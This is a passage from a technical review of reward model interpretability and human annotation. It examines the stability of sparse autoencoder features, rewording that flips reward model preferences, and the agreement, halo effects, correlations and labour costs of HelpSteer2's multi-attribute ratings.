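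The highest-ranked feature shows that a relevance rating can be right even when the description is doubtful. GPT-4o gave feature 1472 the maximum rating and described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its contrast score is +0.59, which means it is more active in the chosen, presumably safer answers. One explanation is that the feature responds to any mention of a harmful subject, including in an answer that objects to it. Someone who relied on the description alone would probably guess that the score was negative.

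### Whether the same features appear again

An explanation is also less convincing if retraining the autoencoder would change it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a dispute about this in language models. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are still similar.

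Two sets of features can produce the same reward but explain it differently. Suppose a reward is *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the activations of two features. A second autoencoder might describe the same space with *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2, which makes the reward √2*u*. For an answer with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the first version attributes 3 points to *a* and 1 to *b*, while the second attributes all 4 points to *u* and none to *v*. The rewards are equal for every answer, so accuracy tests can't determine which explanation is better.

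*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures a feature's stability as the probability that a closely matching feature appears in an independently trained autoencoder. It found that stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden state and predict text. Unstable features had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare surface patterns. If SARM's reward also depends mainly on stable features, its explanations could survive retraining. But SARM learns its weights from preferences, so it could put a large weight on a feature that matters little for predicting text.

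Training SARM twice, with autoencoders from different starting points, would settle the question. One could then match the two models' features and measure how much of the reward gap between answers comes from matched features. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. Independent researchers had apparently not retested SARM's feature names by October 2026, although Wang and colleagues used SARM as a baseline for personalisation.

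*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a different kind of instability, in which small changes to the wording reverse a reward model's preference. In one method, GPT-4o replaces the words that most influence the reward with near-synonyms until the preference flips. Another adds a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. For example, a reward model preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, but switched to the wrong date when the correct answer ended with a warning that it might be misleading and the wrong answer ended with a claim to be helpful and safe.

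A classifier that used sparse features detected these reversals much better than one that used raw hidden states. Suppressing the features that the changes had activated too strongly also reduced wrong preferences, without retraining the reward model. This suggests sparse features can isolate some causes of a reward model's mistakes. These results don't show how often ordinary rewording causes such mistakes, because the first method searches for a failure until it finds one. Adding a warning also arguably changes what an answer says.

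A feature that separates good answers from bad ones may be detecting some difference other than quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to look for features of good reasoning in a language model. The high-reward solutions were typically longer, and the features that seemed to mark good reasoning mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. The contrast scores in SAFER and SARM could have the same problem, since chosen and rejected answers can differ in many ways besides safety.

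### Sparse features inside an attribute score

Nothing about a sparse autoencoder requires the reward model to give up attributes. Suppose that someone trains one on ArmoRM's final hidden state. If *d_j* is the decoder's direction for feature *j*, *e* is the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and *W*_corr holds the weights for correctness, the correctness score becomes

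$$r_{\text{corr}} = \sum_j z_j\,\big(W_{\text{corr}}^\top d_j\big) + W_{\text{corr}}^\top b + W_{\text{corr}}^\top e$$

The first term gives each feature's contribution to correctness, the second is a constant, and the third is the part of the score that the features don't explain. SARM has no unexplained part because it discards everything in the hidden state that its encoder does not capture. Nadaf's library already includes this kind of analysis for a model's single reward direction, and adapting it to use one attribute's weights would be a small change.

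Tracing attribute scores to features is therefore possible in principle, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues suggest, although the features would need the same tests as SARM's. In the earlier example of two correctness heads, a dictionary with separate features for content and length would show that one head gives content a weight of 0.8 and the other only 0.2. But if content and length always appeared together in the autoencoder's training texts, the autoencoder might learn a single feature for both, and the two heads would again look the same.

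## How people rate attributes, and whether the ratings are reliable and distinct

A reward model's attribute scores are only as good as the ratings it was trained on. If two people rate the same answer very differently for coherence, the model has no stable target to predict. The model also learns correctness and helpfulness as one quality if people nearly always give them the same rating, and no analysis of its features will separate them.

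Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is a good dataset for examining both problems. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published its annotation guidelines and measured how much annotators agreed at three stages of the work.

### The rating task

An annotator for HelpSteer2 sees a prompt and two answers to it. The annotator skips the task if it contains personal information, needs fluency in another language, requires coding or asks about the assistant itself. Otherwise the annotator rates one answer on five attributes and then does the same for the other:

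| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does everything the user wanted |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or doesn't attempt the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child could follow | Language of an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer |
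| Verbosity | As short as it could be | Very long for what the prompt asked |

The complexity and verbosity scales only describe the answer, so a high mark on either isn't necessarily good. Annotators also pass or fail each answer for safety, say how confident they are, and tick boxes for specific faults, such as a contradiction or missing information.

In one example from the guidelines, a user provides a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence with the same content also gets 4 for correctness and coherence, but only 3 for helpfulness, because the user asked for one word. Under the guidelines, annotators should therefore distinguish a correct answer from a helpful one.

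### What changed from HelpSteer

In the original HelpSteer, each prompt had four answers, and one annotator rated each answer. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate answers independently rather than compare them in pairs, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. About 200 annotators worked on the dataset after taking an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings.

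HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, which reduces the mental load on annotators. Rating them in sequence was also meant to calibrate the scores, so that a much better answer gets a much higher score. Early trials had suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, so at least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five needed the extra pair.

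Wang and colleagues at Nvidia then kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. Scale AI, which supplied about 1,000 annotators for the project, removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. The final dataset leaves out about half of all the annotations and contains 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

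### Agreement by attribute

Agreement rose at each stage for every attribute. The middle column reflects both clearer instructions and the removal of outlying ratings, and the next column adds the removal of disputed samples:

| Attribute | Initial agreement | After improvements | Final agreement | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
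| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights. It compares how far apart two people's ratings of the same answer are with how far apart they would be by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

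*D*_same is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same answer. *D*_chance is what that average would be if each person's ratings were shuffled among the answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

Kappa depends on how much the answers vary and on how far apart the annotators' ratings are. Suppose one person rates four answers 4, 3, 1 and 0, and another rates them 4, 2, 2 and 0. The average squared difference is 0.5, and chance would give 4.5, so kappa is 0.89. Now suppose all four answers are good, and the ratings are 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 4, 4. The average squared difference is still 0.5, but chance would give only 0.375, so kappa falls to −0.33.

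Agreement on coherence is low partly because most answers in HelpSteer2 are coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4, so there is little variation for annotators to agree about. Annotators differ by roughly as many points on coherence as on helpfulness. The published standard deviations imply a root-mean-square gap between two people's ratings of about 0.8 points for helpfulness and 0.7 for coherence. If those standard deviations describe averages of three ratings, both gaps are about 0.9.

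The coherence ratings are still weak training data. A reward model learns from differences between answers, and much of the recorded difference in coherence is disagreement between annotators. Few answers are incoherent enough to provide a clear contrast.

### How discarding disagreement raises kappa

Kappa can rise because people are rating better, or only because someone has removed the ratings that disagreed. As an extreme example, suppose annotators ignore the answers and toss a coin to choose between 0 and 4. In three cases out of four, the first three ratings don't all match, so two more people rate the answer. With only two possible values, at least three of the five ratings must be the same. Keeping the three most similar ratings therefore always leaves perfect agreement, and kappa is 1 even though the ratings contain no information about the answers.

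Real annotators read the answers and use the whole scale, so the effect in HelpSteer2 is smaller. Better instructions must also explain part of the improvement from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness. The team clarified, for example, whether annotators should consider earlier turns when rating coherence. But the published figures don't separate the effect of better instructions from that of selecting ratings. The final rise to 0.791 came entirely from removing disputed samples.

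Removing answers that raters disagree about makes sense when the aim is a clean training set. If people can't agree whether an answer deserves 0 or 4, an average of 2 may be a poor target. But the final figures then measure only the consistency of the retained ratings, not how consistently people can do the task. A deployed reward model will still have to score the kind of answer that the filter removed.

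The last filter considered only helpfulness, but agreement on correctness rose by 0.078, almost as much as the 0.085 for helpfulness. Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. The answers that divided people on helpfulness must largely have been the ones that divided them on correctness. This could happen because they disagreed about a fact that affects both ratings, or because their overall impressions influenced both.

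Pairwise preferences went through similar filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. The team kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed pairs where these still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it further to 0.878.

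The filter can discard a strong minority view. If four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, it selects the three closest scores, −1, 2 and 3, and drops the −3 from the person who thought the first answer much better. The remaining scores still span four points, so the filter removes the whole pair.

Annotators' raw pairwise preferences were hardly more consistent than their initial ratings of helpfulness (0.465) and correctness (0.472). Initial agreement on the other three attributes was lower, between 0.169 and 0.342, so Zhang, Shi and colleagues' criticism that attribute ratings are subjective and variable applies better to those three. The comparison with preferences is approximate because the scales differ and the preference figure may include work done after the instructions improved.

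### Whether correctness and helpfulness are separate

Reliable ratings can still fail to distinguish two attributes. These are the correlations of each attribute with helpfulness:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so they share 89% of their variance (the square of the correlation). That leaves 11% unshared, compared with 27% in HelpSteer. A regression on all four other attributes explained 73.0% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings. Correctness alone explained 72.7%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together added only about 0.3 percentage points.

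Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a better predictor in HelpSteer2 because newer models nearly always write coherently, so overall quality depends more on factual errors. The change in method probably contributed too, since HelpSteer used one annotator per answer, while HelpSteer2 selected three whose ratings agreed. If the published correlation uses the average of those three ratings, it contains less random error and would be higher even for the same answers.

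Part of the overlap comes from the definitions. Helpfulness is an overall rating, and correctness includes covering everything the prompt requires. In HelpSteer's training example, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One answer copies the passage's first sentence, which is true. It gets 0 for helpfulness and only 1 for correctness, because it doesn't do the task. A reward model trained on such ratings could correctly give a true statement a low correctness score, which would mislead a user who reads that score as a judgement of factual accuracy.

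### The halo effect

Annotators may also fail to rate two qualities separately even when their definitions are distinct. In what psychologists call the halo effect, a rater's overall impression of a person influences the ratings of that person's separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were more strongly correlated than he thought plausible. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent more highly.

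*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on both works in a study of how people judge AI answers. The same thing could easily happen with HelpSteer2's attributes. For example, an annotator who finds an answer about tax law fluent and well organised might rate its correctness highly without checking the figures.

### A check for shared errors

The published figures allow a rough test for this kind of error. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average of *n* ratings is when a single rating has reliability κ:

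$$R_n = \frac{n\kappa}{1+(n-1)\kappa}, \qquad R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

Averaging three ratings therefore gives a reliability of about 0.92 for both helpfulness and correctness. Independent errors in the two ratings would weaken the correlation between them, so it could be no higher than about 0.92 even if the two qualities were identical. The observed correlation is 0.943, which suggests that some errors affect both ratings, and that a rater who overrates an answer's helpfulness tends to overrate its correctness too.

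A simple model shows how much the errors might contribute. Assume that each averaged rating consists of a view that annotators have in common and a personal error, and that both ratings have reliability *R*. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = R\,\rho_{\text{common}} + (1-R)\,\rho_{\text{error}}$$

where ρ_common is the correlation between the common views of the two qualities and ρ_error is the correlation between the personal errors. With *R* = 0.92, a perfect correlation between the common views would require an error correlation of about 0.29. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the common views would still need a correlation of about 0.94. The overlap between correctness and helpfulness is therefore mostly something that annotators share, and hiring more of them would not remove it.

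This test has several weaknesses:

- The kappa values come from ratings selected for agreement, so they probably overstate how reliable an ordinary rating is. A lower reliability would lower the ceiling and strengthen the evidence of shared errors.
- Kappa is not exactly the reliability that the formula requires, because it also penalises one annotator for being stricter than another. If the reliability of a single rating were about 0.85 instead of 0.79, independent errors could produce the observed correlation.
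- The published correlation may or may not use averaged ratings. If it uses individual ratings, the ceiling is only about 0.79, and the evidence of shared errors is much stronger.

HelpSteer avoids the last uncertainty because only one person rated each answer. If the errors in its correctness and helpfulness ratings were independent, their correlation of 0.85 would require a single rating to have a reliability of at least 0.85. HelpSteer2's guidelines come largely from HelpSteer, yet its annotators' initial agreement was only about 0.47 for both attributes. One person's ratings of correctness and helpfulness therefore seem to match each other better than two people's ratings of the same attribute, though this is not proof, because the two datasets had different answers and annotators.

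Ratings of correctness and helpfulness can share errors without a halo effect, because an annotator who wrongly believes an answer's main claim would reasonably rate it too high on both. The two qualities may also really coincide in this dataset, since a wrong answer to a factual question is rarely helpful. Agreement between annotators can't show whether their common view is accurate or whether the same confident tone impressed them all.

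In either case, a reward model trained on these ratings will produce correctness and helpfulness scores that are near duplicates on answers similar to its training data, so it means little if a decomposition attributes the reward to one instead of the other. The scores could diverge on a new kind of answer, but the training data contain few examples of how the two attributes differ.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

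A person who rates one answer higher than another should also prefer it when comparing the two. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose between two answers just after rating them, and their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When the two ratings were the same, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale evidently loses some distinctions that people can make.

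Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found much more conflict between ratings and comparisons when different people did the two tasks. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs of the same answers and could call a tie. They combined three people's judgements for each task and converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner.

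Most of these conflicts were mild. In about 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the methods picked opposite winners in 14.2%. In one case, the people comparing answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the people rating answers marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Some of the conflict between ratings and comparisons would also occur if both groups did the same task. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons by checking one person's choice against the majority choice of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63% (40.6% for exact matches, plus half of the 45% where only one side was a tie). By this measure, the two methods agree about as well as people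 doing the same task.

The comparison probably understates the effect of the method, because two groups of three should agree better than one person and a group. Still, the main figure of about 60% doesn't mean that 60% of ratings would mislead a reward model. The study is also old, used short answers from a weak model, and didn't look at separate attributes.

The decision to rate two answers together may also affect the scores. When people scored each answer while looking at both, their scores implied a different preference from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on different qualities when they see two answers, although ordinary disagreement could again explain much of it. If their explanation is right, a 3 in HelpSteer2 may not mean the same as a 3 in HelpSteer, even though the scales match.

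Whether people rate answers or compare them can also change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0.

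### What people say they value and what they reward

Researchers who use attribute labels also assume that words such as "factual" describe what people respond to in an answer. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in an October 2026 working paper, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important various attributes of AI answers were to them. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer overall from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they rated their preferred answer on seven of the attributes.

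Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of 29,347 answers and estimated how each one related to the overall rating, holding the others constant. The survey had not asked about length, but length had the strongest association:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
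| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations are small, at 0.09 and 0.07 on a standardised scale. Longer answers may contain more information, so participants may not have mistaken length for accuracy. Even so, ratings meant to measure other attributes can pick up a length effect, like the one in the example of two correctness heads.

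The text measures are crude. The one for factual and informative content counts numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer (0.01). Unsurprisingly, then, people who said they valued an attribute gave little extra weight to the text measure designed for it (an average effect of 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08).

Participants who considered an attribute important gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.85 points. However, the models' average ratings on different attributes were highly correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.92. This could be a halo effect, or some models could simply be better at everything. When Chen and colleagues removed the part common to all attributes, the effect fell to 0.29 points, so the labels carry some separate information.

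Participants who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven abstract attributes did not predict that weight. Asking people whether an answer is too long for the prompt may therefore work better than inferring their length preference from a general attribute.

Length mattered much less in HelpSteer2, where an answer's character count had a correlation of 0.08 with helpfulness. A separate verbosity scale and trained annotators may have reduced the influence of length. But HelpSteer2's answers averaged almost 1,500 characters, while PRISM's had a median of 57 words, so extra length may have been more useful in PRISM. The HelpSteer2 correlation also covers answers to different prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt.

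### Labels that are wrong on only one attribute

Averages by attribute can hide training examples whose label is sound for one attribute and bad for another. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, looked for such examples in the training data of a reward model that scores generated videos on five dimensions, including visual quality and how well the video matches its text prompt.

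Self-influence was estimated for each video and dimension. It is roughly how strongly one training label affects the weights that predict that dimension. A label that contradicts the rest of the data tends to have high self-influence, but an unusual, correct label can too, so a high value is a reason to check the label and doesn't prove an error.

Videos with high self-influence on one dimension often had low self-influence on another. Among the 1% of videos with the highest self-influence for matching the text, 84.8% had the lowest possible label on that dimension. Many of these labels looked too harsh on inspection. One video for the prompt "a knight on horse walks through the fog" had a label of 1, but the people who checked it gave it a 4.

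Wang and colleagues corrected the labels in this 1% and retrained the model. The correlation between its text-matching scores and human labels rose from 0.506 to 0.516, while the other four correlations changed by about 0.003 or less. Removing the most suspicious videos raised the average correlation from 0.683 to 0.696 when they chose the videos separately for each dimension, but lowered it to 0.678 when they chose them by a combined score.

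These gains are small, and self-influence doesn't measure whether annotators agree. Checking a random sample of labels in the same way would show whether the suspicious ones were worse than the rest. Still, the results suggest a weakness in HelpSteer2's last filter, which kept or dropped whole samples based on how well annotators agreed about helpfulness. It can discard a good verbosity rating or keep a disputed coherence rating. An alternative would be to leave only the disputed rating blank, since a loss like ArmoRM's can skip missing values.

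### Getting more separate ratings

Clearer definitions could remove some of the overlap, even with the same raters. Correctness is the obvious attribute to split, because it combines accuracy with completeness. If these were rated separately, the sentence copied from the blue-light passage could score high on accuracy and low on completeness. Helpfulness would still overlap with both, because it is an overall rating. A developer could leave it out of the decomposition and use it only to check whether the more specific attributes explain overall quality.

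The checkboxes in HelpSteer2 already make some of these distinctions. Annotators can mark that an answer contains incorrect information, contains irrelevant information or leaves out something important. To mark incorrect information, an annotator has to identify a definite fault, which probably leaves less room for a general impression than a five-point scale. The halo effect could still influence the result, because someone who dislikes an answer may search harder for mistakes. Measuring agreement on each box, and the correlations between boxes, would show whether the boxes work better than the scales.

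Another option is to have a different person rate each attribute. One annotator's personal error could then not affect both correctness and helpfulness, though more people would have to read each answer. Anyone with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings could first estimate the benefit by correlating one person's helpfulness ratings with another person's correctness ratings of the same answers. Under the simple model above, this correlation should be about 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 when both ratings come from the same person. If the two correlations were nearly equal, using separate annotators would help little.

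Separate annotators would not remove a bias that they all share. Detecting such a bias requires answers whose properties are known in advance. For example, a researcher could make a correct answer false by changing one figure, while keeping its length, tone and layout the same. If annotators gave both versions the same correctness rating, they would be rating something other than accuracy. The researcher could also test whether annotators rate true but unhelpful answers as correct. Adding both kinds of answers to the training data would also give a reward model more examples in which the attributes differ, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer2 doesn't cover all combinations of attributes equally.

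## What multi-attribute annotation costs

Hiring a different annotator for each attribute, or making answers whose properties are known in advance, could produce better ratings, but both would cost more. Zhang, Shi and colleagues already consider attribute ratings too expensive. The cost of each extra attribute depends on how annotators spend their time.

### The parts of the cost

A simple estimate of the labour cost of a rated dataset is

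$$C = \frac{N\,m\,w}{s}\,\big(R + K\,t\big)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Answers in the finished dataset |
| *m* | Annotations kept for each answer |
| *w* | Wage per unit of time |
| *s* | Share of all annotations that the developers keep |
| *R* | Time to read the prompt and the answer and check its claims |
| *K* | Number of attributes |
| *t* | Time to choose a rating for one attribute |

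An annotation here is one person's ratings of one answer on all *K* attributes. People have to make *Nm*/*s* annotations, and each one takes time *R* + *Kt*. An extra attribute adds only *t* to each annotation, because the annotator has already read the answer. An extra annotator has to read the answer and rate every attribute. If developers discard half of the annotations, they have to pay for two annotations to keep one.

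The formula leaves out the vendor's margin and the costs of guidelines, training and quality control, which can be large. For HelpSteer2, at least two people reviewed each annotation, and people rather than models wrote 5.9% of the answers.

### How much work went into HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's 21,362 answers have three annotations each, which is what remained after Wang and colleagues excluded about half. That implies

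$$\frac{21{,}362 \times 3}{0.5} \approx 128{,}000$$

annotations in total. This is an estimate, because "about half" is a rounded figure. If the true share excluded was 45%, the total would be about 117,000, and if it was 55%, about 142,000.

The average of 3.41 annotators per answer gives a lower figure of about 81,000 annotations, since there must have been around 23,700 answers before the last filter removed about 10% of the samples. Annotators whom Scale AI judged unreliable probably made most of the other 47,000 or so, which other people then had to redo. If so, unreliable annotators added more to the project's annotation work than the extra annotators it brought in to settle disagreements.

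The original HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers with one annotation each, or around 185 usable annotations from each of its 200 annotators. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators made about 128 each, and half of those were discarded. Counting the discarded ones, HelpSteer2 took about six annotations for every answer in the finished dataset. Both datasets use the same five attributes, so the increase in annotations per answer came entirely from annotating answers more than once and discarding some of the results.

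The extra effort may have been worthwhile. Reward models trained from the same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 66.1 on the four main categories of RewardBench with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2, though better answers and different prompts could explain part of that gap. A third scored 73.9 after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for which people compared over 160,000 pairs of answers. A dataset can therefore cost more per answer and still be cheaper overall, if fewer answers are enough to train a reward model. These comparisons don't show that the attributes were responsible for the higher scores, because the datasets also differ in age and in how carefully people annotated them.

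### When reading takes most of the time

Nvidia has not published annotation times or pay for HelpSteer2. The table below combines the dataset's estimated 128,000 annotations with an assumed wage of $20 an hour and two sets of assumed times. One set is for annotators who read long answers and check facts. The other is for annotators who read short answers and think harder about each rating.

| | Long answers (assumed) | Short answers (assumed) |
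|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking | 180 s | 30 s |
| Choosing one rating | 10 s | 20 s |
| Whole annotation, one attribute | 190 s | 50 s |
| Whole annotation, five attributes | 230 s | 130 s |
| Share of time spent reading, five attributes | 78% | 23% |
| Total cost, one attribute | $135,000 | $36,000 |
| Total cost, five attributes | $164,000 | $92,000 |

Rating five attributes instead of one raises the cost by 21% when answers are long and by 160% when they are short. The short-answer figure fits the criticism by Zhang, Shi and colleagues much better.

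The table also shows how much discarded annotations add to the cost. If the developers could have used every annotation, they would have needed half as many. In the long case, that would have saved $82,000, nearly three times the $28,000 cost of the four extra attributes. In the short case, it would have saved $46,000, less than the $57,000 the extra attributes cost.

The usual alternative to attribute ratings is a pairwise preference. An annotator who states a preference reads both answers and makes one choice, while one who rates both answers on five attributes reads them and gives ten ratings. If a choice takes as long as a rating, the preference takes 370 seconds under the long assumptions and the ratings take 460, or 24% more. Under the short assumptions, the times are 80 and 260 seconds.

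HelpSteer2 probably lies between the two cases. Its average prompt has 713 characters and its average answer 1,493, so a prompt with two answers comes to roughly 620 words. At 250 words a minute, reading all of it takes two and a half minutes, or about 75 seconds per answer. If the five ratings for an answer take 50 to 100 seconds, they account for 40% to 57% of the time spent on each answer when annotators check nothing, and less when they look things up.

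Using a different annotator for each attribute might reduce the halo effect, but it raises the total time per answer from *R* + *Kt* to *K*(*R* + *t*), because every annotator has to read the answer. With five annotators, the time rises from 230 to 950 seconds in the long case and from 130 to 250 in the short one. The increase is larger in the long case, where having a single annotator rate an extra attribute adds proportionally less time.

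### Measured times and prices

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found that detailed feedback took only 9% longer to give than a plain preference. Four annotators compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions about reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and scientific papers. They averaged 419 seconds per pair when they gave only a preference, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list.

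The difference is surprisingly small for the amount of extra work. Annotators marked about five passages per answer and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which makes about ten passages and 40 ticks per pair. That is hard to do in 36 seconds, so annotators probably marked passages during time they would otherwise have spent rereading and comparing. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing between two long answers already requires people to read carefully and work out their reasons. They also excluded unusually long times to reduce the influence of breaks, which could have removed some slow but genuine work.

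The extra feedback was cheap but inconsistent. All four annotators worked on the same 100 items, and they showed almost no agreement on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't see this as error, because nobody had to mark every good or bad point. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to have a language model revise an answer using one person's comments. An attribute score, however, has to predict how people in general would rate an answer, so labels this variable would need many more annotators.

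*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger increase in annotation time when professional annotators give more detail. The 32 annotators read conversations of three to five turns and judged which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, or chose neither. This took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds. They then watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud. This took another 309 seconds for harmlessness and 275 for helpfulness, about five times as long as the judgement.

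The procedures could explain much of the difference between the two studies. CH-Wang et al. collected the details while people were reading. He et al. collected them afterwards, when annotators had to go back through the conversation, the replies and their decision. Speaking in full sentences also takes longer than ticking boxes. The studies also differ by a factor of seven in the time for a plain judgement, so the gap between the two assumed reading times in the table is not extreme.

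In their 2023 work on fine-grained rewards, Wu and colleagues paid annotators the same base rate of $1.50 per question for detailed feedback as for pairwise preferences, plus $0.30 if there were three or more passages to read. Each task took about six minutes and paid about $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour.

Equal pay per question does not mean equal cost per answer, because the detailed task covered one answer and the pairwise task covered four:

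| | Detailed feedback | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Answers read per question | 1 | 4 |
| What the worker provided | Marked errors, missing information and a corrected answer | Choices for 6 pairs |
| Pay per question | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Pay per answer | $1.65 | $0.41 |

By this measure, detailed feedback cost four times as much. But for the detailed feedback, workers also had to rewrite the answer, which a rating task wouldn't require. They also read the same source passages in both tasks, whether they judged one answer or four. The figures therefore don't show what marking the errors alone would have cost.

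Wu and colleagues also report that people agreed more on each kind of error than on pairwise preferences, and attribute this to the errors' more concrete definitions. Two workers agreed on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was missing information 85% of the time. If similarly concrete definitions also reduced disagreement in attribute ratings, developers could discard less work, which might offset some of the extra rating time.

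Marked passages, spoken reasons and corrected answers are not attribute ratings, and none of these studies measures how much time each added attribute takes. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning annotators to rate the same answers on one, three or five attributes. In a line fitted to the average times, the slope would estimate *t* and the intercept would estimate *R*. Recording agreement between annotators would also show whether they rate each attribute less carefully when there are more of them.

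Until someone runs such an experiment, the criticism that extra attributes always raise costs substantially has little direct support. They probably add little to the cost when annotators have to read long answers closely anyway, but they can account for a large part of it when answers are short.

### Attributes that need more annotators

In the formula, *K* is separate from *m* and *s*, but more attributes can also mean more annotators and more discarded work. HelpSteer2's last filter checked agreement only on helpfulness. If the developers had required agreement on all five attributes, and 90% of answers had passed each test independently, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, would have passed all five. Each remaining answer would then have cost 52% more than with one test, even if the extra ratings took no time. Real attributes are correlated, so the loss would be smaller.

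People also agree less about some attributes than others. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of what it would cost to make up for this. At the initial level of agreement in HelpSteer2, the average of three helpfulness ratings has an estimated reliability of 0.72. Matching that would take about five annotators for verbosity, six for complexity and 13 for coherence. If every annotator rated every attribute, the developers would need 13 annotators for all of them, and the whole project would cost more than four times as much as with three.

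Spending that much on coherence would not be sensible, because it hardly varies in HelpSteer2. It would be cheaper to add some incoherent answers or leave the attribute out. But the calculation shows why the number of attributes is a poor guide to cost. A sixth attribute might add only a few seconds to each annotation if people judge it consistently, but could require many more annotators if they don't.

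### Careful checking and specialist annotators

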